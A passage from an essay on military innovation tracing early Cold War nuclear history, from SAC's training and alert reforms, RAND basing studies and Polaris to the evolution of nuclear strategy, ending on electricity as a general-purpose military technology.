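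On September 3, 1949, a B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of radioactive debris from the Soviet test. The American detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes, so scientists had reason to be careful. More planes collected samples, which Los Alamos and a private company, Tracerlab, analyzed separately. The navy found debris in rainwater at Kodiak, Alaska, and in Washington, D.C. British planes found more north of Scotland after the Americans warned that the contaminated air was heading there. From the mixture of radioactive elements, which decay at known rates, the scientists worked out that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August. A panel that included Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, agreed.

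Truman did not believe at first that the Soviets had tested a bomb, and he had his advisers check again. When he announced the news on September 23, he spoke of an "atomic explosion" and did not mention a bomb. As late as January 1953, just after leaving office, he said he was not convinced that the Russians had a working one. The announcement surprised the Soviet government, which had not known that anyone could detect a test from so far away. It had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own program.

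NSC 68 called for a massive military buildup, partly in response to the first Soviet atomic test. Burr argues that having the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's plan to invade the South, which it did in June 1950.

American air force analysts thought that Soviet bombers could already reach the northwestern United States with atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. In June 1950, ten months after its monopoly ended, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. Its practical advantage was far greater then than it had been during most of the monopoly.

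## Strategic Air Command and Polaris: building a force around the bomb

By early 1949 Strategic Air Command (SAC) was less short of atomic bombers, but few of its crews could have hit the right part of a city. General Curtis LeMay, who had taken command in October 1948, showed this in January with a mock bombing attack on Dayton, Ohio.

### The attack on Dayton

The crews had to fly at 30,000 feet at night and aim by radar. LeMay gave them three-year-old photographs of Dayton, about the best they could have hoped to have of a Soviet city. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), an official Air Force history, reports that nearly two-thirds of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 7,000 feet. The average error was 10,090 feet, almost two miles, which was more than three times the typical miss that Harmon's committee assumed four months later.

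LeMay later said that not one aircraft had completed the mission as briefed. *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger, 2014) reports that SAC's own records are less damning. In one group that was supposed to send 15 bombers, six turned back and three more could not "bomb" because their radar failed. LeMay also had an interest in making the command he had inherited look bad, and he had set a much harder test than the crews were used to. But the poor results were not limited to one night, since a smaller exercise in May went little better.

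Before LeMay arrived, crews had usually practiced at about 15,000 feet, partly to spare the engines and partly to get better scores. They aimed at reflectors that showed up clearly on radar. Kenney, the previous commander, was often away giving speeches and left most of the work to his deputy, Clements McMullen. To make up for a shortage of people, McMullen had each crew member learn several jobs. A pilot was also supposed to train as a navigator, bombardier, flight engineer and radar operator, which McMullen expected to take about four years. SAC's official history, quoted in Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012), concluded that the program "almost destroyed all proficiency in the combat units."

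In 1948 Vandenberg, the air force chief, asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to find out how good the crews of Strategic Air Command (SAC) were. After ten weeks of visits and more than 100 hours in the air with them, Lindbergh reported that the average SAC pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. He wanted SAC to keep crews together and let them concentrate on delivering atomic bombs.

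Kenney had begun to improve SAC before LeMay took over. In 1947 SAC started putting flying commanders in charge of the support units on their bases. Before that, they had often had to ask a non-flying administrator for help. Under Kenney, SAC also held its first bombing competition and formed its first two squadrons of tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Moody thinks Kenney had also made real progress in preparing units to move overseas quickly.

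### What LeMay changed

LeMay began with the Air Force's priorities. At a conference of its senior commanders in December 1948, the head of its supply organization said he had ordered his staff to put the atomic offensive first in money, people and time. When the Air Force cut its planned strength from 70 groups to 48, it left SAC almost untouched. LeMay guarded SAC's priority closely. When the supply organization asked him for a couple of good lieutenant colonels to help buy bombers, he replied that he could spare no one.

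He then rebuilt SAC one unit at a time, starting with the 509th. He ended the cross-training, banned the reflectors and kept changing the targets, altitudes and directions of approach so that crews could not memorize a route. Ground teams followed the bombers by radar, measured the wind and calculated where each imaginary bomb would have landed. According to Meilinger, SAC made 888 of these scored runs in 1946 and 43,722 in 1950.

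LeMay wanted every crew to do each job the same way. His staff defined the jobs precisely, set a standard for each and tested people constantly. In June 1949 he opened a school in New Mexico. Each wing, the main flying unit on a base, sent three crews at a time to learn the standard procedures together and then teach them to the wing's other crews. After eight classes, bombing scores had improved by more than 50 percent. Inspectors also began to arrive at bases without warning and tell the commander to carry out his war plan as if fighting had started.

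In return, LeMay offered rewards that the rest of the Air Force resented. In December 1949 he got permission to promote 237 first lieutenants to captain "on the spot", outside the normal system. The men could lose their new rank, and if one failed a test flight, his whole crew might lose theirs. LeMay also pushed for family housing and replaced open barracks with rooms for two. When the Army's engineers objected to the rooms, he hired local builders.

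*The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1976* (Hopkins, 1976), an official chronology, records the growth of the force. The bomber and tanker figures below are sums of its counts for each type of aircraft.

| December | People | Bombers | Tankers | Bases in the US | Bases overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 37,092 | 148 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1948 | 51,965 | 556 | A few | 21 | 0 |
| 1950 | 85,473 | 520 | 126 | 19 | 1 |
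| 1953 | 170,982 | 762 | 502 | 29 | 10 |
| 1956 | 217,279 | 1,650 | 824 | 36 | 19 |
| 1960 | 266,788 | 1,735 | 1,094 | 46 | 20 |

In LeMay's first two years, SAC added more than 33,000 people while its number of bombers fell slightly. It had been short of people to fly, repair and supply the aircraft it already owned. Its fleet grew rapidly later, after the Korean War led Congress to pay for more aircraft.

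Better aircraft did not immediately produce better bombing. The first B-47, a jet far faster than the older propeller-driven bombers, reached SAC in October 1951. Seven of the 17 wings in the 1953 bombing competition flew B-47s. One came ninth, one tenth, and the other five finished at the bottom, behind crews flying older planes. No B-47 wing won the main trophy until 1955.

The B-47 also could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling. SAC's first tankers were converted B-29s that trailed a hose and let the fuel run down it. In March 1949 a bomber refueled this way four times and flew nonstop around the world in 94 hours. From 1951 a larger tanker, the KC-97, could just match the B-47's slowest speed and pump fuel through a rigid pipe. In 1954 SAC's aircraft connected in midair about 142,000 times.

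By the end of 1956 SAC could send more than 1,000 bombers and tankers on simulated combat missions over North America and the Arctic within two weeks. Time's *Operation Powerhouse* reported that every plane took off on schedule and every refueling succeeded. The magazine got much of its information from SAC, which was not a neutral source, but the command had clearly changed a great deal since Dayton.

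In the year to June 1960, SAC cost $1.74 billion to run, almost as much as the whole Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Its bases, aircraft and other property were worth $15.7 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but even if prices had doubled, the property would have been worth about four times what the Manhattan Project cost. The small cost of preparing the 509th during the war is therefore a very poor guide to the long-run cost of fielding nuclear weapons.

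SAC's experience also shows that "little organizational change," which Horowitz says is all nuclear weapons require, can mean either little threat to an organization's leaders or little work. SAC needed years of hard work to build its nuclear force. Horowitz is still right in the first sense, which is the one he uses, because the change gave the bomber pilots who ran the Air Force more money and prestige.

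### Where should the bombers wait?

Overseas bases were the obvious answer to the problem of range. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a force that could make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period from overseas as from the United States. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, worked at RAND, a California research organization that did studies for the Air Force.

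RAND had begun a broader study of bases in the summer of 1951, in answer to questions from the air staff, and sped it up the next year at Vandenberg's request. The full report, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, measured each possible base by four distances:

- to the targets
- to the best places for entering Soviet air defenses
- to the source of the base's supplies
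- to the places from which the Soviet Union could attack it

Basing bombers closer to their targets saves fuel and tankers, but it lengthens the supply line and puts the bombers within easier reach of a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore compared whole systems of bases. For each system, they estimated the cost of extending the bombers' range and supplying the bases, how many bombers enemy fighters would shoot down, and how many would be lost on the ground before takeoff.

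SAC planned to move its bombers to forward bases when war threatened and fight from there. Wohlstetter and colleagues found that a surprise Soviet attack with only a modest number of bombs could destroy a large part of the force on those bases. The United States could therefore have the world's largest bomber force and still lack a second-strike force, meaning a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. The researchers recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for brief refueling stops.

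Some airmen thought that Wohlstetter wanted to give up overseas bases. He replied in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) that they were "indispensable". His argument was only about how the bases supported the deterrent force.

SAC slowly moved toward what RAND recommended. In August 1954 two wings of B-47s tested a plan to take off from Georgia and fly a simulated bombing mission before landing in North Africa. Hopkins describes this as a new concept for SAC. But LeMay had been arguing for longer range and aerial refueling since 1948, so the change was not due to RAND alone. SAC kept sending whole wings overseas for 90 days at a time until 1958, and the number of its overseas bases rose from 11 in 1954 to 30 in 1957.

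### Fifteen minutes' warning

RAND's analysts were already worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles, which the new bases would not protect against. In another paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that SAC's planned defenses would be "entirely ineffective" against these missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by about 1960.

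SAC responded with a plan for ground alert, under which it would keep a third of its bombers and tankers loaded and fueled, with crews living close enough to take off within fifteen minutes. SAC already had the aircraft, but its wings didn't have enough people or the right organization to keep them ready day and night. A wing in Georgia and its neighbor tested the idea from November 1956 to March 1957. After two more trials, SAC began the alert at several bases on October 1, 1957.

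SAC then had to reorganize its wings. It gave each B-47 wing a fourth squadron because crews now rotated through alert duty, planning, flying and a day off. It also centralized maintenance, which Hopkins considers the most important part of the reorganization, and took over all B-47 crew training. It began splitting its large B-52 wings, each with 45 bombers on one base, into units of 15 on separate bases, so that a few missiles could not destroy so many at once.

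In May 1960, three and a half years after the first trial, SAC reached its goal of having one-third of its bombers on alert. By July 1961, half were on alert. Crews ran to their planes whenever the alarm sounded, often without knowing whether it was an exercise. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile 2015) describes how pilots started the engines while navigators decoded a message to find out.

### A missile that the Navy had not asked for

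Submarines offered a different kind of protection, because an enemy would have to find them before it could attack them. But in the mid-1950s many naval officers did not want to build long-range ballistic missiles. They feared that the missiles would take money from ships and aircraft, and the Navy was already developing a winged missile that submarines could launch from the surface. The Navy's aircraft and weapons bureaus also competed for control of missile work.

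In 1955 the government told the Navy to join the Army in developing a missile called Jupiter. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new head of the Navy, supported the project, and in December Rear Admiral William Raborn became director of a new Special Projects Office to run it. Raborn was an aviator who had served in the weapons bureau, and Watson considers his selection a brilliant compromise that kept both the aviation and weapons bureaus cooperating. The office was supposed to have only 45 officers and 45 civilians, rely on the bureaus for technical help, and close once the missile was ready. It was responsible for the entire system, including the submarine and its bases, and was exempt from much of the Navy's usual bureaucracy.

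Jupiter was poorly suited to submarines because it burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous to store and handle in a sealed hull, and was so large that a boat could carry only about four. The Special Projects Office wanted solid fuel, which stays inside the missile ready to burn. In May 1956 the aircraft company Lockheed proposed a solid-fuel version of Jupiter with a 3,000-pound warhead. According to FAS, this version's first stage had six rocket motors clustered around a seventh, so the missile was still very large.

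A smaller warhead solved the problem. At a submarine warfare conference that summer, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that designers could produce a one-megaton warhead small enough for a much lighter missile, according to *Submarines Military*. A missile with a lighter warhead needed less fuel, so it could be smaller and a submarine could carry more missiles. The Navy started designing the missile around a warhead that did not yet exist, as Los Alamos and the Army Air Forces had designed a bomb and its aircraft together. In December 1956 the secretary of defense let the Navy leave the Jupiter program and build the new missile, Polaris.

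The engineers had to solve several other problems at the same time:

- **Launch.** A rocket firing inside a submarine could destroy it. Compressed air therefore pushed the missile out of its tube and up to the surface, where its motor ignited.

- **Navigation.** The crew of a missile on land knows exactly where it is, but any error in a submarine's estimate of its own position adds to the missile's error at the target. The submarine had to track its movements with gyroscopes and other instruments while staying hidden for weeks, then pass an accurate starting position to the missile.

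- **The submarine.** To save time, the Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, the Scorpion, and added a section for 16 missiles. It renamed the boat George Washington.

- **Crews.** A nuclear reactor can keep a submarine at sea for longer than people can reasonably stay aboard. The Navy gave each boat two complete crews of about 130, called Blue and Gold. One trained and rested ashore while the other was on patrol, so the boat could spend much more of its life at sea.

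After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Navy brought the target date for Polaris forward by several years. It accepted a range of about 1,200 nautical miles for the first missiles instead of the 1,500 it had wanted, much as Watson-Watt had accepted an imperfect radar chain to get one in time.

On July 20, 1960, the George Washington fired two missiles from a depth of 50 to 60 feet off Florida. Apple writes in the Spokesman-Review that the first came out of the water at an odd angle, corrected itself and reportedly hit its target 1,300 miles away. The submarine left Charleston, South Carolina, on its first patrol on November 15, less than four years after the secretary's decision, as the Naval Submarine League points out. The Navy commissioned the last of 41 such boats in 1967.

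The Navy sent its first Polaris missiles on patrol before it had tested the whole system with a live warhead. It ran that test on May 6, 1962, when the submarine Ethan Allen fired a missile toward Christmas Island in the Pacific. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, the warhead, which the laboratory had designed, exploded about 1,000 miles away.

### PERT and the people who believed in it

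Polaris made the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, famous as a planning method. The Special Projects Office had to coordinate many companies and an estimated quarter of a million components, according to the consulting firm Booz Allen's *How PERT Transformed Project Management*. Booz Allen helped the Navy and Lockheed create PERT to keep track of the work.

Planners using PERT break a project into tasks and draw a network showing which tasks must end before others can begin. For each task they ask for an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*, and calculate an expected time:

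(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If a valve would take 4 weeks at best, 6 most probably and 14 at worst, the expected time is 7 weeks. The planners then add up the expected times along each chain of tasks. The longest chain, called the critical path, sets the project's earliest likely finish date. A delay on that path delays the whole project, but other tasks may have time to spare.

Booz Allen naturally presents PERT as the answer to the Navy's problem. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky reached a different conclusion in *The Polaris System Development* (1972), a study of the program's politics. He had trouble finding anyone who had relied on PERT, and representatives at the manufacturing plants told him that it must have been someone else. In a passage that Laufer (2014) quotes, Sapolsky wrote that it did not matter whether parts of the management system worked or even existed, as long as "certain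 people for a certain period of time believed that they did".

Those people were the officials who controlled money and checked how the Navy spent it. The computers and colorful charts convinced them that Raborn had the program under control, so they left it alone. The office won its battles for funds and priority, and the engineers could keep working. Four decades later, Engwall returned to Sapolsky's study in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (2012) to examine the part such techniques play in real projects.

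Even on Sapolsky's account, management mattered. One office had authority over the missile, the submarine and the navigation system, and could trade one against another. It also had the time and money to keep going when something failed. PERT probably helped protect these advantages, though nobody can know how much interference Polaris would have suffered without it, since alarm over Sputnik might have been enough to keep the auditors away.

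Sapolsky's finding complicates the blitzkrieg model's account of how rivals catch up. Other agencies and companies soon adopted PERT because it seemed to explain the Navy's success. If he is right, they were copying the part of the program that contributed least to building the missile. The French could at least see German panzer divisions in 1940, but outsiders had little chance of seeing why Raborn's office worked.

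### Fifteen years after Trinity

The first Polaris patrol began fifteen years and four months after Trinity, and six months after SAC had reached its one-third alert. The United States therefore did not have forces that it could reasonably expect to survive a surprise attack until around 1960. This took slightly longer than the ten to fifteen years that Krepinevich estimates for the nuclear revolution. The delay supports the idea, from the blitzkrieg model, that much of the hard work starts once the device exists.

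But slow organization accounts for only some of those years. The United States did not need a second-strike force until the Soviet Union could strike first, and the Soviet arsenal stayed small for several years after 1949. Polaris also needed technology that did not exist in 1945, including hydrogen bombs, submarine reactors and large solid-fuel rockets. The ground alert, which took three and a half years, is a better measure of organizational delay because SAC already owned most of the aircraft. Retraining the bomber crews after 1948 also took a few years. Both periods were long by the standard of 1945 but short compared with the British army's experiments with tanks.

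The bomb also changed what other governments did long before the United States had a good force to deliver it. Stalin started his full-scale bomb program seven months before SAC existed. In November 1946, after Yugoslavia shot down two American transport planes, six B-29s flew along the border of Soviet-occupied territory and visited several European capitals. Hopkins calls this the first use of SAC bombers as an instrument of diplomacy, although none of the six could carry an atomic bomb. The flight is evidence that American officers hoped to benefit from the B-29's reputation, but not that it impressed anyone in Moscow.

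Poor organization hurt SAC less than it hurt the French army in 1940 because no enemy put SAC to the test. An armored division as badly trained as the Dayton crews would probably have lost its first battle, and everyone would have known. SAC's failure over Ohio was secret, so foreign governments still had to assume that its bombers might get through. But the exercise took place during the Berlin blockade, and if a clash over the airlift had led to war that winter, the United States would have had to rely on the same crews.

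## The slow development of nuclear strategy

While SAC was learning to deliver the bomb, other Americans were trying to work out what it was for. Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, stopped studying sea power within days of Hiroshima, according to *Brodie and the Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By February 1946, he, Wolfers and their colleagues were circulating a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the first serious book on atomic strategy.

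### What Brodie saw in 1946

J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, his chapter of the book, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A government that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little from surprise, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth that loss. A good chance of retaliation, or just the attacker's belief that there was a good chance, was enough to deter an attack. Having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference.

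Brodie concluded that the American military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The first step was to make sure the United States could still strike back after an attack, a problem that RAND's basing study and the Polaris submarines later addressed. He also warned that the most dangerous situation would arise if military leaders failed to adjust their thinking, and cited the French general staff of 1940 as an example.

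He wrongly thought nobody could any longer dispute that strategic bombing was decisive. Harmon's committee disputed this in 1949, at least for the number of bombs then available. His argument worked best for an atomic attack on the United States, and was harder to apply to Berlin or South Korea, where an American president might have to use the bomb first.

### Old plans with a new bomb

U.S. military planners at first expected to use the bomb in the kind of war they had just fought. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the first joint plan, in 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine. In Halfmoon, a 1948 plan, the planners expected Allied troops to escape from Europe by sea, as at Dunkirk. Bombers would start the atomic offensive about 15 days later, the navy would blockade Soviet ports, and eventually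 an army would land and retake the continent.

Planning for a long war was sensible because there were so few bombs. The planners also didn't know whether the president would let them use the bombs. In July 1948 Truman told defense officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. That September, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* recommended that the armed forces plan to use atomic weapons, but that nobody decide in advance whether or when to do so. Officials feared that any sign of hesitation might encourage a Soviet attack.

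The hydrogen bomb made the old plans much harder to defend. In 1952, before the first test, Brodie and two colleagues at RAND studied what bombs of 1 to 25 megatons would do to cities. They concluded that large-scale use by both sides "would not fall short of national suicide" (quoted in Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). If that was right, the United States needed a way to protect its allies without carrying out its main threat.

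### Massive retaliation

President Eisenhower's administration was more worried about money. In a January 1954 speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954) said that American security cost more than $50 billion a year and that budget deficits were large. He argued that meeting every attack locally would require the United States to be ready to fight everywhere from the Arctic to the tropics. The United States would instead rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing," a policy that became known as massive retaliation.

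Under a policy paper of October 1953, nuclear weapons were to be "as available for use as other munitions" if fighting broke out. The State and Defense Departments disagreed about what this meant. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, Walter Bedell Smith (1953) told Eisenhower that the State Department took the sentence as permission to plan, not as a decision to use the bomb in every war. He pointed out that in a small war, nuclear weapons might widen the fighting or drive away allies.

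Dulles seems to have had only a vague idea of what he was threatening. According to Burr, Dulles later disputed a statement that megaton attacks on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous destruction. An aide had to arrange a briefing to tell him that successful SAC strikes would cause tens of millions of casualties.

As Soviet forces grew, the American threat to answer a small attack by destroying Soviet cities became less believable, because the Soviets could now destroy American cities in return.

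### The Army reorganizes for atomic war

Massive retaliation left the US Army with little to do and a shrinking share of the budget. Its leaders argued in response that a nuclear war could stay limited, with both sides using small nuclear weapons against troops and sparing cities. Such a war would have been hard to fight, because an army has to gather its forces to win a battle, and doing so makes them an ideal nuclear target.

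General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, chose a new kind of division with five self-contained battle groups instead of three regiments. Each group was small enough that the division could survive losing one to a single bomb. The groups would come together to attack and then scatter. Taylor called it the Pentomic Division, a name he described as "a Madison Avenue adjective". According to *The Airborne Mafia*, a 2025 history of the paratroop generals who then led the Army, all fifteen combat divisions had changed over by June 1958. By January 1959 officers were already studying a replacement, and in 1961 President Kennedy approved a return to divisions with three main parts.

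The design required one general to direct five groups spread over a huge area, but the radios needed to do this did not exist. Taylor gave up heavier guns to make the divisions light enough to transport by air, which left them with less conventional firepower than the infantry divisions of the Second World War. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who had done as much as anyone to promote dispersed atomic warfare, said the result "was really a mess". Nobody worked out how to supply scattered units, since any depot or airfield would also be a target. In the 1957 fiscal year the Army spent more than 43 percent of its research budget on missiles and atomic weapons and 4.5 percent on vehicles, although the design required troops to move quickly.

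The Army also reorganized without an agreed doctrine. It published no new edition of its main operations manual between 1954 and 1962. Williams (2022) adds in *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* that few officers in the battle groups trained in nuclear tactics. He considers escalation the catastrophic problem. In war games, any use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield soon led to the use of many more.

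There had been a warning in a 1955 exercise, when an earlier dispersed division proved no more mobile and no better at atomic operations than an ordinary one. Two successive heads of the Army's staff college also opposed Taylor's lighter version, and he replaced the second.

The German army of the 1920s had also prepared for war with equipment it lacked, but it could use dummy tanks to test whether infantry and armor could move together. The Americans had no exercise that could test whether Soviet commanders would agree to keep a nuclear war small. The Pentomic Division is therefore evidence against the lesson, drawn from the blitzkrieg model, that the boldest reorganizer wins. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, uses it to argue against redesigning the American armed forces around AI too early. Plummer overstates the length of the transformation as nearly a decade. Taylor approved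 the concept in June 1956, and the order to replace it came less than six years later, in January 1962.

### One plan for every weapon

By 1960 the United States had so many nuclear weapons that its commanders' plans for using them conflicted. Strategic Air Command planned to strike about half the scheduled targets and other commands the rest, but several commands often wanted to strike the same target. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, was meant to solve this. It took effect in April 1961. That September, President Kennedy received the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing on the plan, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961).

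The planners had started with more than 80,000 possible targets and chosen 3,729, which they could cover with 1,060 aiming points. American forces could launch 1,685 weapons with fifteen minutes' warning and 3,267 with fourteen hours' warning. The plan's fourteen options differed in how much time the forces had to get ready, not in what the president might want to achieve. He could spare most targets in Eastern Europe and could, in principle, forbid direct attacks on cities. But the briefer warned that leaving anything out carried grave risks, because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole."

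According to Burr, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and about 104 million in China. Even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The planners demanded such a high probability of destroying each target that they assigned several weapons to many targets. They allotted three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki yielded about 20 kilotons. Nobody was responsible for asking how many weapons were enough, so the planners used all they had. Eisenhower, who approved the plan shortly before leaving office, reportedly said it frightened the devil out of him.

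### Schelling and flexible response

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, studied how a government could use a threat it would be mad to carry out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he treated nuclear crises as a form of bargaining in which each side wants to win but both want to avoid war.

Thomas Schelling argued that one way to make a nuclear threat believable was to give up some freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but an attack would have killed thousands of Americans, and a president could hardly have ignored their deaths. Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader may only need to take steps, such as sending troops down a blocked road, that create a risk of nuclear war neither side fully controls, rather than threaten to start one on purpose.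 A government that thinks nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as giving way over Berlin should give way once it believes that standing firm carries more than a 0.1 percent risk of war. The other government can do the same calculation, so the crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk.

Schelling also explained why each side should want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. If both forces are vulnerable, each government may attack just because it fears the other is about to. Forces that can survive an attack remove this reason to strike first.

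The Kennedy administration faced this bargaining problem in the Berlin crisis of 1961. Its strategists did not think Moscow would believe a threat of all-out war over access to the city. They wanted larger conventional forces and a series of steps they could take before all-out war, a policy known as flexible response. By October they had planned a sequence from small probes, through economic embargoes and conventional fighting, to limited and finally general nuclear war. The conventional fighting was meant to show the Soviets "the danger of possibly irreversible escalation", which is close to Schelling's argument. NATO did not formally adopt flexible response until the end of 1967, partly because European governments feared that preparing for a long conventional war would make one more likely.

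The nuclear plan changed even more slowly. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted options that spared cities, and SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, gave him five. But the planners still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). The planners doubted that the Soviets would spare American cities in return, or that commanders could control a selective attack after the first explosions wrecked their communications. Presidents did not get truly limited options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

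### Locks, and living with vulnerability

By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with only a few American guards. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, so a thief, an ally or a rogue officer cannot set it off. The armed forces worried that a lost code could disable a weapon in wartime, and the Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

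McNamara also needed a way to decide how many weapons to buy, because the Air Force could always find more targets. In September 1963 he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that deterrence required the ability to kill 30 percent of the Soviet Union's population and destroy half its industry. He used this standard, which became known as "assured destruction", to argue for 1,000 Minuteman missiles instead of the 1,200 or more that the Air Force wanted. It guided budgets more than war plans, and American forces went on aiming at military targets.

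The United States took longer to accept that the Soviet Union could do the same to it. A secret government committee studied the likely results of nuclear war each year. At first it expected the United States to prevail, but in its final report it described a "nuclear stalemate", according to Burr. In 1969 a Pentagon analyst concluded that any large program to limit the damage would fail, because the Soviets would respond by building more weapons. In 1972, 26 years after *The Absolute Weapon* was published, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, agreeing to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles.

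### Scholars who doubt the nuclear revolution

Political scientists call the effect of mutual vulnerability the nuclear revolution. Robert Jervis, the best-known defender of the idea, argued that once neither side can protect its cities, military victory is impossible and the exact balance of weapons hardly matters. On this view, crises should become rarer and arms races should become pointless.

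In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear powers have kept competing because a stalemate is hard to create and technology can undo it. Better sensors and more accurate missiles make it easier to find and destroy an enemy's weapons. In 2006 they had modeled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it might well destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear arsenal. Critics replied that no leader would risk the country on everything going that well.

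Brendan Green makes a related argument about the 1970s in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He argues that many American officials never trusted mutual vulnerability to last, and used arms control to steer the competition toward areas where the United States had a technological lead. American weapons development supports his argument. The United States began testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1968, and its science advisers had recognized in 1964 that accurate warheads of this kind could threaten Soviet missile silos.

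Lieber, Press and Green are persuasive about what governments bought and planned, but less so in arguing that any president thought he could safely use a nuclear advantage. In 1961, when the American nuclear lead was very large, Kennedy and his advisers briefly considered a limited first strike (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*) but did not attempt it.

### How much did leaders need the theory?

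An essay in The New York Review of Books credits Brodie with finding the "strategic essence" of the bomb in 1946. On that view, the next quarter-century added detail and much confusion. Leaders also became cautious without help from strategists. In 1953, when his advisers presented preventive war as an option, Eisenhower told them, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States did not use the bomb in Korea, although the Soviet Union could have done little to retaliate in kind. The restraint was partly practical, because commanders wanted to save a limited stockpile for Europe, but it came well before Schelling's books or the doctrine of assured destruction.

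In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called the absence of nuclear war either a "stunning achievement" or "stunning good fortune", and did not claim that theory had kept the peace. He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically, and that nobody seemed to think he was exaggerating.

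The case that doctrine mattered is stronger for accidents and loss of control. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to end the crisis without war. Meanwhile, SAC was one step below readiness for war, with an eighth of its bombers in the air carrying nuclear weapons. A frightened president can refuse to order an attack, but his fear doesn't prevent false warnings or ensure that commanders have sensible orders if he is dead.

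Eisenhower had approved secret instructions for commanders who could not reach the president during an attack, and these were among the last parts of nuclear strategy to be fixed. According to Burr, the instructions still required commanders in 1968 to launch a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. That October, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous," and Johnson approved new instructions the next day.

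## Electricity in armed forces: a third pattern

Radar in 1940 depended on radio waves, which the physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in 1888. By then armed forces already had electric telegraphs, searchlights and electrically fired guns. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) treat all of these as parts of one long transformation. They argue that nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers are the wrong kind of example for reasoning about AI, because they are narrow military inventions and AI is a general-purpose technology. The tank is just as narrow, so the objection applies to the blitzkrieg model too.

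Scholars of military innovation have mostly ignored electricity. It was not among the 60 cases that Horowitz and Shira Pindyck reviewed from 73 books and articles, according to an earlier draft of *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021).

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists usually look for wide use, continual improvement and complementary inventions. Wide use means many kinds of use as well as many users. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, whereas a computer can add up a unit's budget or break an enemy's code. Continual improvement means that engineers keep making better versions for decades.

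Complementary inventions are the other changes people must make before the technology brings large gains. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, changes that also required better machine tools. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The jump in productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

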